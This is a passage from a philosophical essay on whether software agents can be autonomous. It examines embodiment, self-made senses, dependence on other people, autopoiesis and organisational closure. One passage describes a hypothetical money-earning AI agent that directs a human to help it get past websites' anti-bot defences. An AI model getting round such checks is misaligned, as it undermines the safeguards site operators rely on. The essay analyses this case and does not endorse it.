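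Many people who doubt that software can be autonomous want a stronger premise, on which an agent needs a body and not just some channel to the world. One reason they give starts from the difference between acting and predicting. A weather forecast has no effect on the weather, so the forecasting program's next input would have been the same if it had produced no forecast at all. An agent's output alters what it senses later, and this lets it learn what it causes. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's records show that the floor is usually dirty when the hall light is on. That is good enough for predicting dirt. But the records don't reveal whether the light causes the dirt or whether people coming home cause both. A machine that could work the switch could find out by turning on the light in an empty flat. Statisticians write the two quantities as

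$P(\text{dirt} \mid \text{light on})$ and $P(\text{dirt} \mid do(\text{light on}))$

The left-hand probability is how often the floor is dirty when the light happens to be on, perhaps 80% of the time. The right-hand probability is how often the floor would be dirty if something turned the light on regardless of who was at home, perhaps 10%.

This is a reason to have effectors, though perhaps not a decisive one. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that a program which never acts could also learn about cause and effect if it had enough relevant observations, and that acting is only a more efficient way to get them. They are right if the observations include other people's experiments. If every record comes from somebody passively watching the hall, more records may not help. But a program that had learned from other people's experiments would know what the switch does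 and still be unable to press it. Premise 2 is about acting, so it doesn't depend on whether they are right about learning.

### Grounding without a body

The most direct recent case against requiring a body concerns intelligence. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world, and grounding as the connection between symbols and things outside them. They compare five established definitions of intelligence and conclude that a system satisfies all of them if it has motivation and can predict, understand causes and learn from experience. They then check whether any of these properties requires a body.

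Motivation requires a ranking of states as better or worse. A system that only predicts text has learned which words tend to follow which, but those patterns don't make one outcome preferable to another, so the ranking has to come from outside the text. Ma and Narayanan see no reason why it must come from a living body. They treat survival as an unusually long and difficult goal among others, and think that a sufficiently complex goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also provide this ranking.

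They argue that prediction doesn't even need grounding, since language models that learned only from the statistics of text predict it well enough to pass for human in conversation. To understand causes, an agent must interact with an environment that has consistent rules, but that environment can be digital. To learn from experience, it needs a way to tell good states from bad ones and a way to reach the good ones, and programs that taught themselves chess and Go had both.

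The chess and Go programs are the strongest examples, because the rules determine who has won and no body is involved. Ma and Narayanan also cite the training of language models on people's ratings, which is less clear-cut. The raters' preferences partly reflect their having bodies, so a defender of embodiment could say that the model gets its grounding secondhand. But people get much of their grounding this way too. Most of us know about uranium only from what others have told us. Ma and Narayanan's claim is about what is possible in principle, and they make a larger concession themselves, that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, and that bodily experience may be the only practical way to get a feel for how physical objects behave.

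They also consider the objection that computers, as physical objects, already have bodies, and answer that any other hardware would compute the same result. That is true of the algorithm in the abstract, but a running process can exhaust its memory or lose power.

To show what intelligence without a body might look like, Ma and Narayanan describe a language model that runs on a server and uses the internet. It keeps notes in files and writes code to make its own tools. A cooperative human sets it a goal, such as earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent might sell code fixes and data processing, or write small programs and charge for access to them. It would track which methods had the highest average return, expand those and try new ones. It would tell the human what to do when it needed to transfer money, verify an identity or get past a website's defences against bots.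 The human only follows direct instructions, and all the ideas have to come from the agent.

A footnote adds that computation and energy are so abundant that running the model costs essentially nothing. Software agents that try to support themselves have to cover their running costs, but this one would keep running even if it never sold anything. The human also does more than the description suggests. Besides choosing the goal, this person carries out physical actions for the agent and provides its legal identity and access to a bank. Relying on a human doesn't make the agent less intelligent, any more than giving orders by radio makes a general less intelligent. But unlike a vacuum cleaner's wheels, which can only malfunction, a human effector can refuse to act.

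So the argument applies to autonomy only with further premises, and Ma and Narayanan don't claim otherwise. They exclude the ability to create new goals from their definition of intelligence, calling it a human property, and say that "an uncaring computer algorithm that only does as instructed could be intelligent". Their agent could therefore have all four properties even if every goal it pursued came from its user. They give a good reason to think that software can have task autonomy without a body, but no reason to think that it can govern itself or that a body would help it do so.

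### How much of a body?

In *An Eye for an ’I’*, Miller (2025) argues the opposite, that embodiment is necessary for agency because an agent must be able to sense and manipulate the world it lives in. She allows that a program can be an agent within a simple game, but thinks its agency is then as limited as the game. One of her examples is Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle from side to side to keep a ball in play. A model that had learned the game struggled when experimenters moved the paddle higher up the screen, while human players adapted quickly. Miller suggests that the humans were still making familiar hand and eye movements, whereas for the model the change was like having to control one's own hand from a metre away. A body would give an agent one stable set of controls for every task. That seems plausible, but a software agent that always used the same few tools might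 have the same advantage.

Other arguments concern how a body's shape can contribute to cognition. *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) describes a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam built to imitate the way crickets move towards a song. They placed its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the processing the robot needed to pick out the right frequencies. Ziemke also reports George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that abstract concepts derive from bodily experience. If people understand "grasping an idea" through having grasped objects, then a robot with no gripper could hardly understand the phrase as we do. Wolfendale's distinction between what enables our kind of mind and what constrains any possible mind applies to both cases. The microphones' spacing reduces the processing a robot needs, and Lakoff and Johnson's theory, if true,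 explains human concepts, but neither implies that an agent without a body couldn't act on goals of its own.

The question is difficult partly because "body" can mean many things. Ziemke distinguishes six notions of embodiment, and the broadest requires only that a system and its environment can each disturb the other. Software can meet this condition, which is the coupling Franklin asks for. But an outcrop of granite on the Antarctic tundra also meets it, because the wind acts on the rock and the rock deflects the wind. A historical notion also requires the system to be the product of past interaction. Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, counts a system as embodied if it has become competent in the environment where it developed. As Ziemke reports, Riegler accepts that computer programs could qualify if they arose by self-organisation rather than explicit design.

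Requiring a physical body excludes software but again counts the granite as embodied, along with tables and chairs. Also requiring sensors and motors could exclude the furniture, but Ziemke doesn't treat that as a separate notion because he finds it hard to say how sensors and motors differ from any other channel of influence. One of his stricter notions requires a body shaped like an organism's, such as a humanoid robot's, and another requires a living body. The remaining notion, social embodiment, concerns the role of posture and facial expression in dealing with others, and Ziemke leaves open whether a machine or a program could have it.

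A physical body in itself therefore contributes very little to agency. Unlike the chair, the vacuum cleaner senses and acts, and software can do both through digital channels. A bacterium differs from the vacuum cleaner in being alive. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* emphasizes this difference, describing embodiment as a self-producing system's dependence on an environment, which makes the environment matter to the system. This dependence may well be important for autonomy, but it belongs to premises 3 and 5, since premise 2 requires only effectors.

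Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that choosing a movement in physical space is no different in principle from choosing the next word. The engineers of a walking robot decided what it would perceive and which movements it could make, and walking doesn't change those decisions. They call such machines glamour muscles because they copy the appearance of living things without helping to design or maintain themselves. An embodied agent, in their sense, is continually involved in working out what its own body is, what it does and whether it holds together. A program that could never move through space might, in the right conditions, be "more embodied than a walking, talking robot".

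They add that present-day programs don't meet this standard, even those that can modify themselves, because a program can change only what its designers let it change, and it can't change those limits. A language model produces strings of text and will never start making salt water taffy, even if that would be useful. The organisms they have in mind can come to sense and do things that nobody could have predicted from how those organisms worked before.

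### Senses that nobody designed

That contrast goes back to the work of Peter Cariani, who studied devices that could build their own sensors. Cariani (1998) points out that a device's sensors fix which distinctions it can make, and its effectors fix which basic actions it can take. Learning usually changes only the connections between the two. If the designer has left out a feature that the task depends on, then no computation on the remaining features can make up for it. Let $w$ be a state of the world and $s(w)$ the readings it produces. Then for any two states $w_1$ and $w_2$, and for every computation $f$,

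$s(w_1) = s(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(s(w_1)) = f(s(w_2))$

If a wet floor and a dry floor give the vacuum cleaner the same readings, no program running on it can respond to them differently.

A large number of possible sensor readings can hide this limit. Bird, Layzell and colleagues give the example of the Khepera in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*. This small research robot has sixteen light and infrared sensors, each of which can register 1,024 values. That allows $1{,}024^{16} = 2^{160}$ sets of readings, more than $10^{48}$, but a Khepera without a microphone still can't hear. They compare a device's basic distinctions and actions to the letters of an alphabet. A device can make new words by learning, but it has to change its own structure to add a letter. Cariani says a device that can choose its own distinctions gains a degree of "epistemic autonomy" from its designer.

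Growing a new sense organ is only one of the methods he describes. A device can also act in order to sense, as small children do when they poke things to see if they move. The vacuum cleaner could spin its wheels briefly and measure how much they slip to tell a wet floor from a dry one without any new sensor. The formula still holds, but the wet and dry floors no longer produce the same readings. So a fixed set of sensors limits an agent with versatile effectors less than it limits one that can only watch.

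Cariani's main example of a device that did add a letter was built by the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask. In 1958 Pask demonstrated a dish of ferrous sulphate solution containing several platinum electrodes. When current flowed between them, threads of metallic iron grew along the paths where it was strongest. A thread conducts better than the solution, so it drew more current. The supply of current was limited, so the threads competed for it, and those that carried none dissolved back into the acidic solution.

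Pask trained the dish by increasing the current whenever it behaved as he wanted. The extra current allowed more growth but didn't specify what should grow. Because vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution all affected the threads, any of these could become an input. In about half a day, Pask grew a structure that responded differently to tones of 50 and 100 hertz. He also grew structures that detected magnetism and differences in acidity. In 1998, these seemed to Cariani to be the only artefacts that had found for themselves which features of the world were relevant to a task.

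Another example came about by accident, when the engineer Paul Layzell was trying to make a circuit that would oscillate at a precise frequency without capacitors, the components that normally set the timing. He built a board with about 1,500 switches, which a computer could set to connect transistors in almost any arrangement. The computer tried random arrangements, scored their output, and bred new ones from the best by mixing and mutating their settings. Since a steady oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, Layzell also rewarded any strong signal, even noise, to get the process started. Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

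Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, using the board's printed copper tracks as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. These signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of each test. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* contrasts the usual artificial evolution of sensors, which searches for a near-optimal solution to a list of requirements, with the history of the mammalian ear. The ear's tiny bones were once part of the jaw in reptiles and amphibians, and before that were gill arches in fish. In both the radio and the ear, a part that had one function took on another. Bird and colleagues think this could happen in Pask's dish and Layzell's board because both were in contact with the physical world and made of parts that had no fixed function and were sensitive to many kinds of disturbance. Engineers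 usually try to remove this flexibility and sensitivity because they make devices unreliable, and some of the evolved circuits failed in other conditions.

Both devices found new means, but only to goals that people had set. Pask decided to reward telling two tones apart with more current, and Layzell wrote the scoring rule that the radios satisfied in a way he hadn't foreseen. Epistemic autonomy therefore isn't enough for self-government. It doesn't seem necessary either, at least in the form of growing new organs. People can't grow new senses such as colour vision, which evolved over many generations, but they can still choose how to live. Cariani does find something similar within a single lifetime in the immune system, which constantly produces new antibodies and makes more of those that recognise an invader, but that isn't how people govern themselves.

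Robotics has not gone far in this direction. According to *Metasensor* (2024), research on evolving robots' sensors often amounts to choosing a combination of sensors from a library supplied by the designer.

Bird and colleagues call it undecided and controversial whether a purely computational process can create new basic distinctions. Whether software agents that write their own tools do what Pask's dish did depends on what the tool does. A program that sorts the agent's existing data more cleverly is one more $f$ in the formula and adds no letter to the alphabet. A program that connects the agent to a network of earthquake sensors lets it respond to tremors that previously didn't affect its input. Cariani would call this a prosthesis. His example is the Geiger counter, which lets people detect radiation by turning it into clicks they can already hear. The agent likewise receives the tremors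 as text or numbers, through a channel it already had.

Beaulieu and Kriegman could reply that the agent's designers gave it permission to write code and use the network. But that permission doesn't specify what the agent can find there, and with money it could even pay somebody to install a new sensor. They also claim that an image classifier, or the hardware it runs on, will never become sensitive to temperature unless someone designs it to. That is probably true of a program that only labels pictures, but not of software in general. A program that timed its own work could detect heat without a thermometer, because its processor would slow down. An agent can therefore add a sense by writing its own tool, though somebody else usually owns the instrument the tool reads and can disconnect it.

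### Who else has to cooperate

An effector gives an agent less independence if it works only while other people allow it to. One rough measure of this is an activity's capability footprint, the volume of physical space containing everything the activity requires. If that space includes other agents who could decide to stop the activity, or equipment that they maintain, the activity is not autonomous. Finding north with a compass can be autonomous even though its footprint extends to the molten iron in the earth's core, because nobody operates the core. Satellite navigation is not autonomous, because it depends on satellites whose owner could switch them off.

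Suppose a household robot switches on a light. The footprint includes the robot, its battery, the switch, the lamp, the wiring, the electricity grid, a power station and the people who keep all of these working. If the house has its own solar panel and battery, the footprint shrinks to roughly the house and the sunlight that reaches it, until the panel needs replacing. The footprint also depends on how one describes the action. A robot with a charged battery can press the switch without anyone's help, but it can't light the room that way if the power station has shut down.

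Suppose a software agent rents a server through a hosting company's website and pays by card. The footprint includes the computer the agent runs on, the network, the hosting company's data centre with its power and cooling, and the bank's systems. The owner of the agent's current computer can stop the process, the bank can decline the payment, and the hosting company can refuse the order or close the account later. If the company requires a customer with a legal identity, a person also has to let the agent use their name. The footprint would also include Ma and Narayanan's cooperative human.

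Dependence on others matters less when there are many of them and they have reasons to keep providing what is needed. We need plants for oxygen, but there is no risk that they will all decide to stop producing it, so we can treat them as part of the environment. An ideal market would work in the same way, because if one hosting company turned the agent away, another would take its money. But fifty hosting companies are not much better than one if they all rely on the same payment network or demand the same proof of identity. The amount of the world an agent depends on is therefore a poor guide to its independence. One person with access to its power switch is more of a threat to it than a forest that covers a continent. If acting autonomously means depending on no humans at all, then nobody who uses mains electricity turns on a light autonomously, although many of these people govern themselves.

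A single activity is also weak evidence of how independent an agent is overall. The robot with the solar panel can light the room by itself, but it may need a technician when its arm breaks. A fairer comparison would combine the footprints of everything the agent has to do to keep running. It would also have to count how many activities the combined footprint supports, because otherwise an agent could improve its score by doing less. By this measure, a body would shorten some of the software agent's chains of dependence but not others. With an arm, the agent could replace a failed disk in its own server, but it would still need somebody to open a bank account for it.

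## Must an autonomous system produce and repair itself?

A robot that replaces the failed disk in its own server is fitting a part that a factory made. A living cell also depends on supplies from outside, but it turns them into its own parts, including the parts that do the making. Many biologists and philosophers think real autonomy begins with this ability. If they are right, premise 5 is too weak, because it requires only that a system keep itself running, which a machine could do with spare parts made elsewhere.

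### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-making. It describes a network of processes that makes the components and boundary it needs to continue. Their standard example is the cell. Its metabolism turns nutrients into the fats and proteins of the membrane. The membrane controls what enters and leaves, and keeps enzymes and other molecules close enough to react. The membrane would decay if metabolism stopped, and metabolism would stop if the membrane burst, because the cell's contents would drift apart.

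In 1974 Maturana, Varela and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of this circle. Particles of raw material drift on a grid, and a catalyst joins them in pairs to make links. The links bond into a chain, which may close around the catalyst. Raw material can pass through the chain but links cannot, so new links collect inside. When a link in the chain decays, one of these spare links can drift into the gap and repair it. In the 1990s, Barry McMullin tried to reproduce the model and found that the original program contained a rule missing from the published description. Without that rule, the spare links bonded to each other and could no longer repair the chain.

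The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman put energy at the centre of his account, while it has little role in Maturana and Varela's. When gunpowder burns in the open, the hot gas spreads in every direction and does no useful work. In a cannon, the barrel leaves the gas only one way out, so the gas pushes out the ball. The barrel is a *constraint*, something that limits what a process can do and so channels it. Energy does useful work only where there are constraints, but making a constraint also takes work. People made the cannon's barrel, but a cell uses the energy it releases to build its own constraints, which channel the next release of energy into building more.

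Maël Montévil, Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio turned this idea into a definition. A constraint changes how a process goes but stays the same itself for as long as the process takes. An enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out of it intact, though over hours or days it will wear out and the cell will have to replace it. Write $C_j \rightarrow C_i$ when $C_j$ constrains a process that makes or maintains $C_i$. A set of constraints is closed if, for every $C_i$ in it, there are other members $C_j$ and $C_k$ such that

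$C_j \rightarrow C_i \rightarrow C_k$

Each constraint thus owes its existence to another member of the set and helps to maintain another. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a case from the biochemistry of the cell that one can reduce to three lines:

- enzymes → build → the membrane and its transport proteins
- the membrane and its transport proteins → regulate → the chemical conditions inside the cell
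- the chemical conditions inside the cell → fold into working shape → new enzymes

The last line leads back to the first. Theorists call this circular dependence organisational closure, although matter and energy still flow through the cell. The robot vacuum cleaner also contains many constraints, such as gears, brushes and circuits. Some of them protect others, as the dust filter protects the motor, but no part of the machine makes a filter.

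### Why Jaeger thinks algorithms remain tools

Jaeger builds on closure to argue that organisms and algorithms differ in three ways. The most important is that organisms manufacture themselves, which he thinks is where their goals come from. A cell's basic goal is to go on existing. Nobody assigned it this goal, which comes from the way the cell is organised to maintain itself. An algorithm gets its objective, its data and the computer it runs on from people. They can also store it, delete it and reload it without making it work worse, whereas a cell is precarious and has to keep using energy to exist.

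Organisms also don't separate symbols from matter, whereas engineers keep software apart from hardware so that one computer can run many programs. DNA resembles software in that groups of three letters in a gene stand for particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. But the enzymes that read DNA are themselves made of proteins that earlier readings produced, while a computer's program doesn't make the processor that runs it. The genetic code also determines only the order of the amino acids. The resulting chain folds into a working protein only in the right chemical conditions, which the whole cell has to maintain.

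Jaeger's remaining difference concerns the world a system deals with. He borrows the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, in which somebody has defined every possible situation and option in advance, and large worlds, in which nobody has. Chess is a small world, and he thinks every algorithm operates in one, however big. To solve a problem by searching through options, a system must first settle which options are relevant, but that is another problem with its own options, and so on without end. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) make a similar argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* about affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. They hold that nobody could list all of an object's possible uses beforehand, so no algorithm, even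 one that controls a robot, can find new ones.

Jaeger concludes that algorithms are and will remain "tools for real agents". He would like to rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". He expects a general intelligence, if anyone ever creates one, to come out of a biology laboratory.

The argument about large worlds is the weakest part of this case. An algorithm doesn't need a list of possible results to reach a new one. Paul Layzell's evolutionary search had no entry for "radio receiver", but it produced a circuit that used the copper tracks on its board as an aerial. Roli and colleagues could answer that the physical board made this possible, but robots also have physical parts, and Roli and colleagues don't exempt robots from their argument. Jaeger's own example is a bacterium, which can tell food from poison because evolution gave it mechanisms to do so. The bacterium inherited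 its answer to the problem of relevance, and Jaeger doesn't explain why an answer that a machine gets from its designers or its training should count for less.

Software and hardware are separate in the computers we have chosen to build. Jaeger allows that an algorithm could overcome this separation by generating its own hardware to its own specifications, though he thinks this would take a new kind of computing and much more adaptable materials. His argument therefore depends on self-manufacture. It can't be that a system with a maker is always a tool, because an organism assembled in Jaeger's biology laboratory would have makers too, and what would matter to him is that it now produced and maintained itself.

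### What keeps a robot from having free will

The biologist Farnsworth (2017), in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?*, reaches a similar conclusion about existing robots but allows that future ones might qualify. For a system to have free will, he says, there must be a definite entity that has it. At least two courses of action must really be open to this entity. A non-random process inside it must generate its will, by which he means a plan based on a goal and on information about its own state. The last condition is that it would have acted differently in similar circumstances if its will had been different.

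To choose for a reason, a system also needs a model of itself that predicts what would follow from each option, and a goal of its own by which to compare the results. For what philosophers call deep free will, it must also choose its goals, guided by a higher goal. By Farnsworth's count, the system that steers a bacterium towards sugar has one level of goals, because it pursues sugar by settings it cannot alter. It would have two if it could adjust those settings according to a plan of its own. He thinks that most or all vertebrates have at least two levels and that humans probably have the most. But no system chooses its highest goal, which always comes from chance, evolution or design.

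Farnsworth estimates that a handful of ordinary programs could do all this with little computing power. Robots fail because they aren't definite entities in his sense. A Mars rover drives itself, but people gathered its materials, assembled it, programmed it and gave it its purpose. The rover and its design team together may form a closed system, but the rover alone is an extension of the team, like a very sophisticated hammer.

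To say exactly what closure would be, Farnsworth uses a chemical model called an autocatalytic set. It starts from a supply of simple molecules. Some molecule in the system has to catalyse every reaction, and the reactions have to be able to build every other molecule in the system from the supply. If A and B are the simple molecules, the smallest example with two products is

$A + B \rightarrow AB$, with $BA$ as the catalyst

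$A + B \rightarrow BA$, with $AB$ as the catalyst

Each product speeds up the making of the other, and neither needs an outside catalyst once a little of both exists.

It is less clear why free will should require a system to produce and repair itself. Farnsworth admits that material self-construction "may not be essential to ensuring self-determination". He adopts it mainly to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson, who argued that nobody is truly responsible for their actions because nobody made themselves the way they are. But even a cell doesn't meet Strawson's standard, since it inherits its organisation from a parent cell, and Farnsworth ultimately accepts that no agent is ultimately responsible for itself. If partly making oneself is enough, a robot that has formed most of its habits by learning could qualify too.

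A system can stop being a tool without producing and repairing itself. The rover is plausibly an extension of its team while the team is giving it targets. If the team retired and the rover went on choosing its own routes, nobody would be using it as a tool, but it would be no closer to organisational closure.

### Can a computer model a closed circle?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen held that engineers could not give a machine closure by writing it into a program. He started from Aristotle's notion of an efficient cause, which is whatever brings about a change. In a chemical reaction, Rosen took the efficient cause to be the enzyme. A system is *closed to efficient causation* if it produces all of its own efficient causes. The 1974 grid model is not closed in this sense because nothing in it makes the catalyst.

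Let $f$ be the metabolism, which turns raw materials $a$ into products $b$. Because enzymes wear out, something has to renew $f$ from those products, and Rosen called this repair, $\Phi$. But $\Phi$ wears out too. To avoid an endless series of repairers, he let the products themselves renew $\Phi$, which in his mathematics they can do only under a special condition:

$f(a) = b$

$\Phi(b) = f$

$b(f) = \Phi$

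Everything that acts in one equation is produced by another, and only $a$ comes from outside. But $f$ depends on $\Phi$, which depends on $b$, which depends on $f$. Rosen thought that an algorithm has to build its results from things already defined, and that this circle has no place to start. He concluded that no computer could fully simulate an organism.

Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart published a counter-model in 2009. They used λ-calculus, a notation for functions with the same computing power as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In λ-calculus, any function can take any other as its input, or even itself. Substituting Rosen's equations into one another leaves a single condition on $f$:

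$f = \big(f(a)(f)\big)\big(f(a)\big)$

The right-hand side is a recipe for turning one function into another. In λ-calculus every such recipe has a fixed point, a function that the recipe leaves unchanged, and there is a standard way to write it down. So an $f$ that satisfies the condition exists, and $b$ and $\Phi$ follow from it. Programmers rely on the same fact whenever they write a procedure that calls itself.

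This refutes the claim that circularity alone makes closure uncomputable, but it doesn't show that λ-calculus adequately describes life. The equations have a trivial solution, a function that returns itself for any input. In that solution metabolism, repair and products are all the same thing, whereas in a cell they are distinct. Mossio and colleagues suggested that closure to efficient causation may leave out relevant properties of living systems, and that a richer definition might still face obstacles to computability.

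In the 1990s, Walter Fontana and Leo Buss filled a simulated vessel with λ-calculus expressions that collided at random. Each collision applied one expression to another and added the result to the mixture. When the researchers banned expressions that merely copied themselves, groups formed whose members kept regenerating one another.

Jaeger accepts that λ-calculus can capture closure, but also cites Rosen's view that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Both can be true only if the incompleteness comes from something other than closure. In any case, Fontana and Buss's expressions do no more to maintain the computer they run on than a simulated cell does. By Rosen's standard, that computer is an external efficient cause.

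### Could organisms use something that no algorithm can?

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, pursue the broader suspicion that some part of life or mind is not algorithmic. They mention Rosen's claim but don't rely on it. They also concede a strong argument against their own view. A living thing must respond consistently to hold itself together, and responses that consistent are probably regular enough for an algorithm to describe.

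Their doubt comes from agency. If every cognitive process is a chain of computable steps, each step follows from the one before, and they see no point at which the agent could decide anything. They therefore conjecture that organisms may exploit some non-computable feature of the physical world, small enough to leave an organism's organisation intact but large enough to disrupt the chain. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that undecidability exists outside mathematics.

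Moving from computable to non-computable processes wouldn't help with the difficulty they describe. A process could follow strict laws that no algorithm can calculate, and each state would still determine the next, so the agent would have no more alternatives than before. Randomness would allow more than one next state, but Farnsworth rejects it for the reason most philosophers give, that a random event inside me is not my choice. He relies instead on the philosopher Christian List's argument that several courses of action can be open to an agent when it is described as an agent, even if physics determines what each of its particles does. If List is right, computable agents can also choose.

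The evidence that Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands offer is also a poor basis for contrasting living things with computers. In one experiment, an evolutionary search configured the transistors on a chip to steer a robot by sight. The circuits it found relied on stray electrical effects peculiar to that chip and worked much worse elsewhere, even on another part of the same chip. Attempts to write an algorithm that behaved in the same way failed. This shows that a physical device can be very hard to model, but not that no algorithm could model it. The device was also made of silicon, so whatever effects it relied on are not unique to living things.

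### Metabolism and the glider

In 1999 the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden drew the distinction between simulated and real self-production more precisely by identifying three senses of "metabolism". In the weakest sense, a thing metabolises if it uses energy to exist and behave. The vacuum cleaner meets this standard, and so do virtual creatures, the simulated organisms of artificial-life research, because the computer's electricity sustains them.

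A stricter sense of autonomy requires a system to collect, store and use its own energy. A robot could do this, and a robot vacuum cleaner comes close when it returns to its dock to recharge. A virtual creature usually has only a number labelled "energy". The creature dies when that number falls to zero, even though the computer running it has as much power as before.

In Boden's strongest sense of metabolism, an organism uses its energy budget to build and maintain its own body through a web of chemical exchanges that keep each other in balance. She says virtual creatures lack this because they have no body to build. They exist physically as patterns of charge in a memory chip, which they neither made nor maintain. She thinks robots without biochemistry also lack metabolism in this sense, and that this is the sense that matters for life.

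The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has examined the best candidate for self-production in a purely computational world. The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, takes place on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, looks like this:

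```
. # .
. . #
# # #
```

At every step, two of the glider's five cells die and two new ones come alive. After four steps the same shape reappears one square further along the diagonal, and none of the original cells has stayed alive throughout. Like a living body, the glider persists although its material constantly changes.

Beer treats each birth, death and survival of a cell as a process and works out which processes supply the conditions for others. He counts the dead cells around the five live ones as part of the glider, because a birth in the wrong place there would break the pattern. The processes form an interdependent network that rebuilds the pattern and maintains its boundary, much as Maturana and Varela's definition requires. The glider need not have made the rules of its world to qualify, just as a bacterium need not have made the laws of chemistry.

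But a glider on an empty grid will travel for ever without doing any work, because nothing in its world runs down. It doesn't need Kauffman's cycle and has no metabolism in Boden's strongest sense. It therefore has the circular pattern of production without the work of keeping a material body in existence, though the two always go together in a cell. If the pattern alone confers constitutive autonomy, the glider is constitutively autonomous. Someone who requires the work can deny this, but then has to explain why the work matters. The glider doesn't govern itself on either view, so a self-producing pattern isn't sufficient for self-government.

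### Necessary for life or for autonomy?

Constitutive autonomy requires closure, because closure is roughly what the term means. Life plausibly requires it too. It is still unclear whether a system needs closure to set its own goals.

The patient on a ventilator already gives some reason for doubt, and diabetes bears directly on closure. A person with type 1 diabetes makes little or no insulin, the hormone that regulates the body's use of sugar, so a constraint that her metabolism depends on comes from a factory. She can still decide how to live. A defender of closure will correctly reply that the rest of her body still produces and maintains itself. The case shows only that a person doesn't become less self-governing with each part that somebody else supplies.

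Tomczyk tests the question on systems that are not themselves alive. One is a person working so closely with a device, such as a smartphone, that each continually affects what the other does next. She argues that the pair meets Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for agency because it forms a distinct system for the task, starts its own activity and pursues something of value to itself. Although she describes the pair as self-organising, it does not manufacture the phone. If the pair is an autonomous agent, autonomy does not require a system to produce all its parts.

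That assumption is doubtful. Tomczyk allows an observer to draw the system's boundary in different places for different purposes, and reports a similar suggestion by Fred Cummins about a cat that warms her kitten. If the cat and kitten are treated as a single system, the source of the kitten's movement is inside it. But Barandiaran and colleagues introduced the condition of individuality so that identifying an agent would not depend on an observer. In the case of the person and the phone, the person also supplies all the motives, and it seems simpler to say that a person is using a phone.

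Groups are a better test, because a group can have rules that none of its members chose. People in a queue follow its rules, and the queue lasts only while they do. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann argued that social systems even produce themselves. In his theory, their components are communications rather than people, and each communication gives rise to more. On this view, a company consists of its orders, reports and decisions, and it can outlast everyone who works there.

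John Mingers, a critic whom Tomczyk discusses, objects that a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave or belong to several groups at once. Luhmann avoids this objection by leaving members out of the system, but Mingers says Luhmann then doesn't explain where communications come from. For example, somebody has to read an order and reply to it, and Luhmann's theory puts that person in the system's environment.

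Tomczyk concludes that a system needn't be alive to be autonomous, but grants that her examples meet the conditions because of their living parts. The examples are evidence that closure of the whole system is unnecessary, but they don't show that a system can be autonomous without any closure, since each includes a human being whose body makes and repairs itself. A company made up only of software agents would be a better test, because it could exchange orders and reports without any living members. It might count as self-producing under Luhmann's theory, while Jaeger would presumably call it a large and complicated tool.

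All the undisputed examples of self-government are people or groups of people. We would expect this if only self-producing systems could govern themselves, but also if evolution happened to produce self-governing agents before engineers did. To choose between these explanations, we would need a reason to think that a goal can belong only to a system that produces itself.

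## When is something good or bad for the machine itself?

If the robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck under a sofa, its owner is left with a dirty floor, but it isn't obvious that the vacuum cleaner is any worse off. Premise 3, that an autonomous agent acts for the sake of states of affairs that it values, is about what matters to the agent itself. Supporters of the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that Francisco Varela and others founded in the early 1990s, think that nothing can matter to such a machine, because it doesn't have to do anything to exist. If they are right, that is a reason why only a system that produces itself can have goals of its own.

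### From staying alive to having a standard

The argument owes much to the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared an animal with a target-seeking torpedo. Both sense their surroundings and steer by what they sense. But the torpedo exists whether its mechanism is running or at rest, while an animal whose internal activity stops is dead. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, call the torpedo's way of existing "being by being" and the animal's "being by doing". Their argument has roughly four steps:

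1. A precarious system ceases to exist unless its own activity keeps it going.
2. Some conditions therefore favour its continued existence and others threaten it.
3. Which conditions these are depends on how the system works, not on what an observer wants.
4. The system therefore has a standard of its own, by which things go well or badly for it.

Oxygen illustrates step 3. It keeps people alive and kills the bacterium that causes tetanus, and nobody has to decide that this is so.

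The vacuum cleaner fails at step 1, since it is still the same machine when its battery is flat. Froese and Ziemke don't think a designer could fix this by adding needs to the program. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view these inputs only complicate the connection between its sensors and motors, and are motives only to an observer.

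Self-production by itself provides only a crude standard, because a system that merely keeps producing itself either survives a disturbance or doesn't. As long as it survives, nothing in it registers that its situation has got worse. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore added a further condition, adaptivity. Let $m$ be the margin between the system's present state and the nearest limit of its viability. When $m$ is small, an adaptive system distinguishes between

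$dm/dt < 0$ (heading for the limit) and $dm/dt > 0$ (moving away from it)

and acts to turn the first into the second. A person who gets cold starts to shiver long before the cold would kill her. With adaptivity, things can be better or worse for a living system, and not just fatal or harmless.

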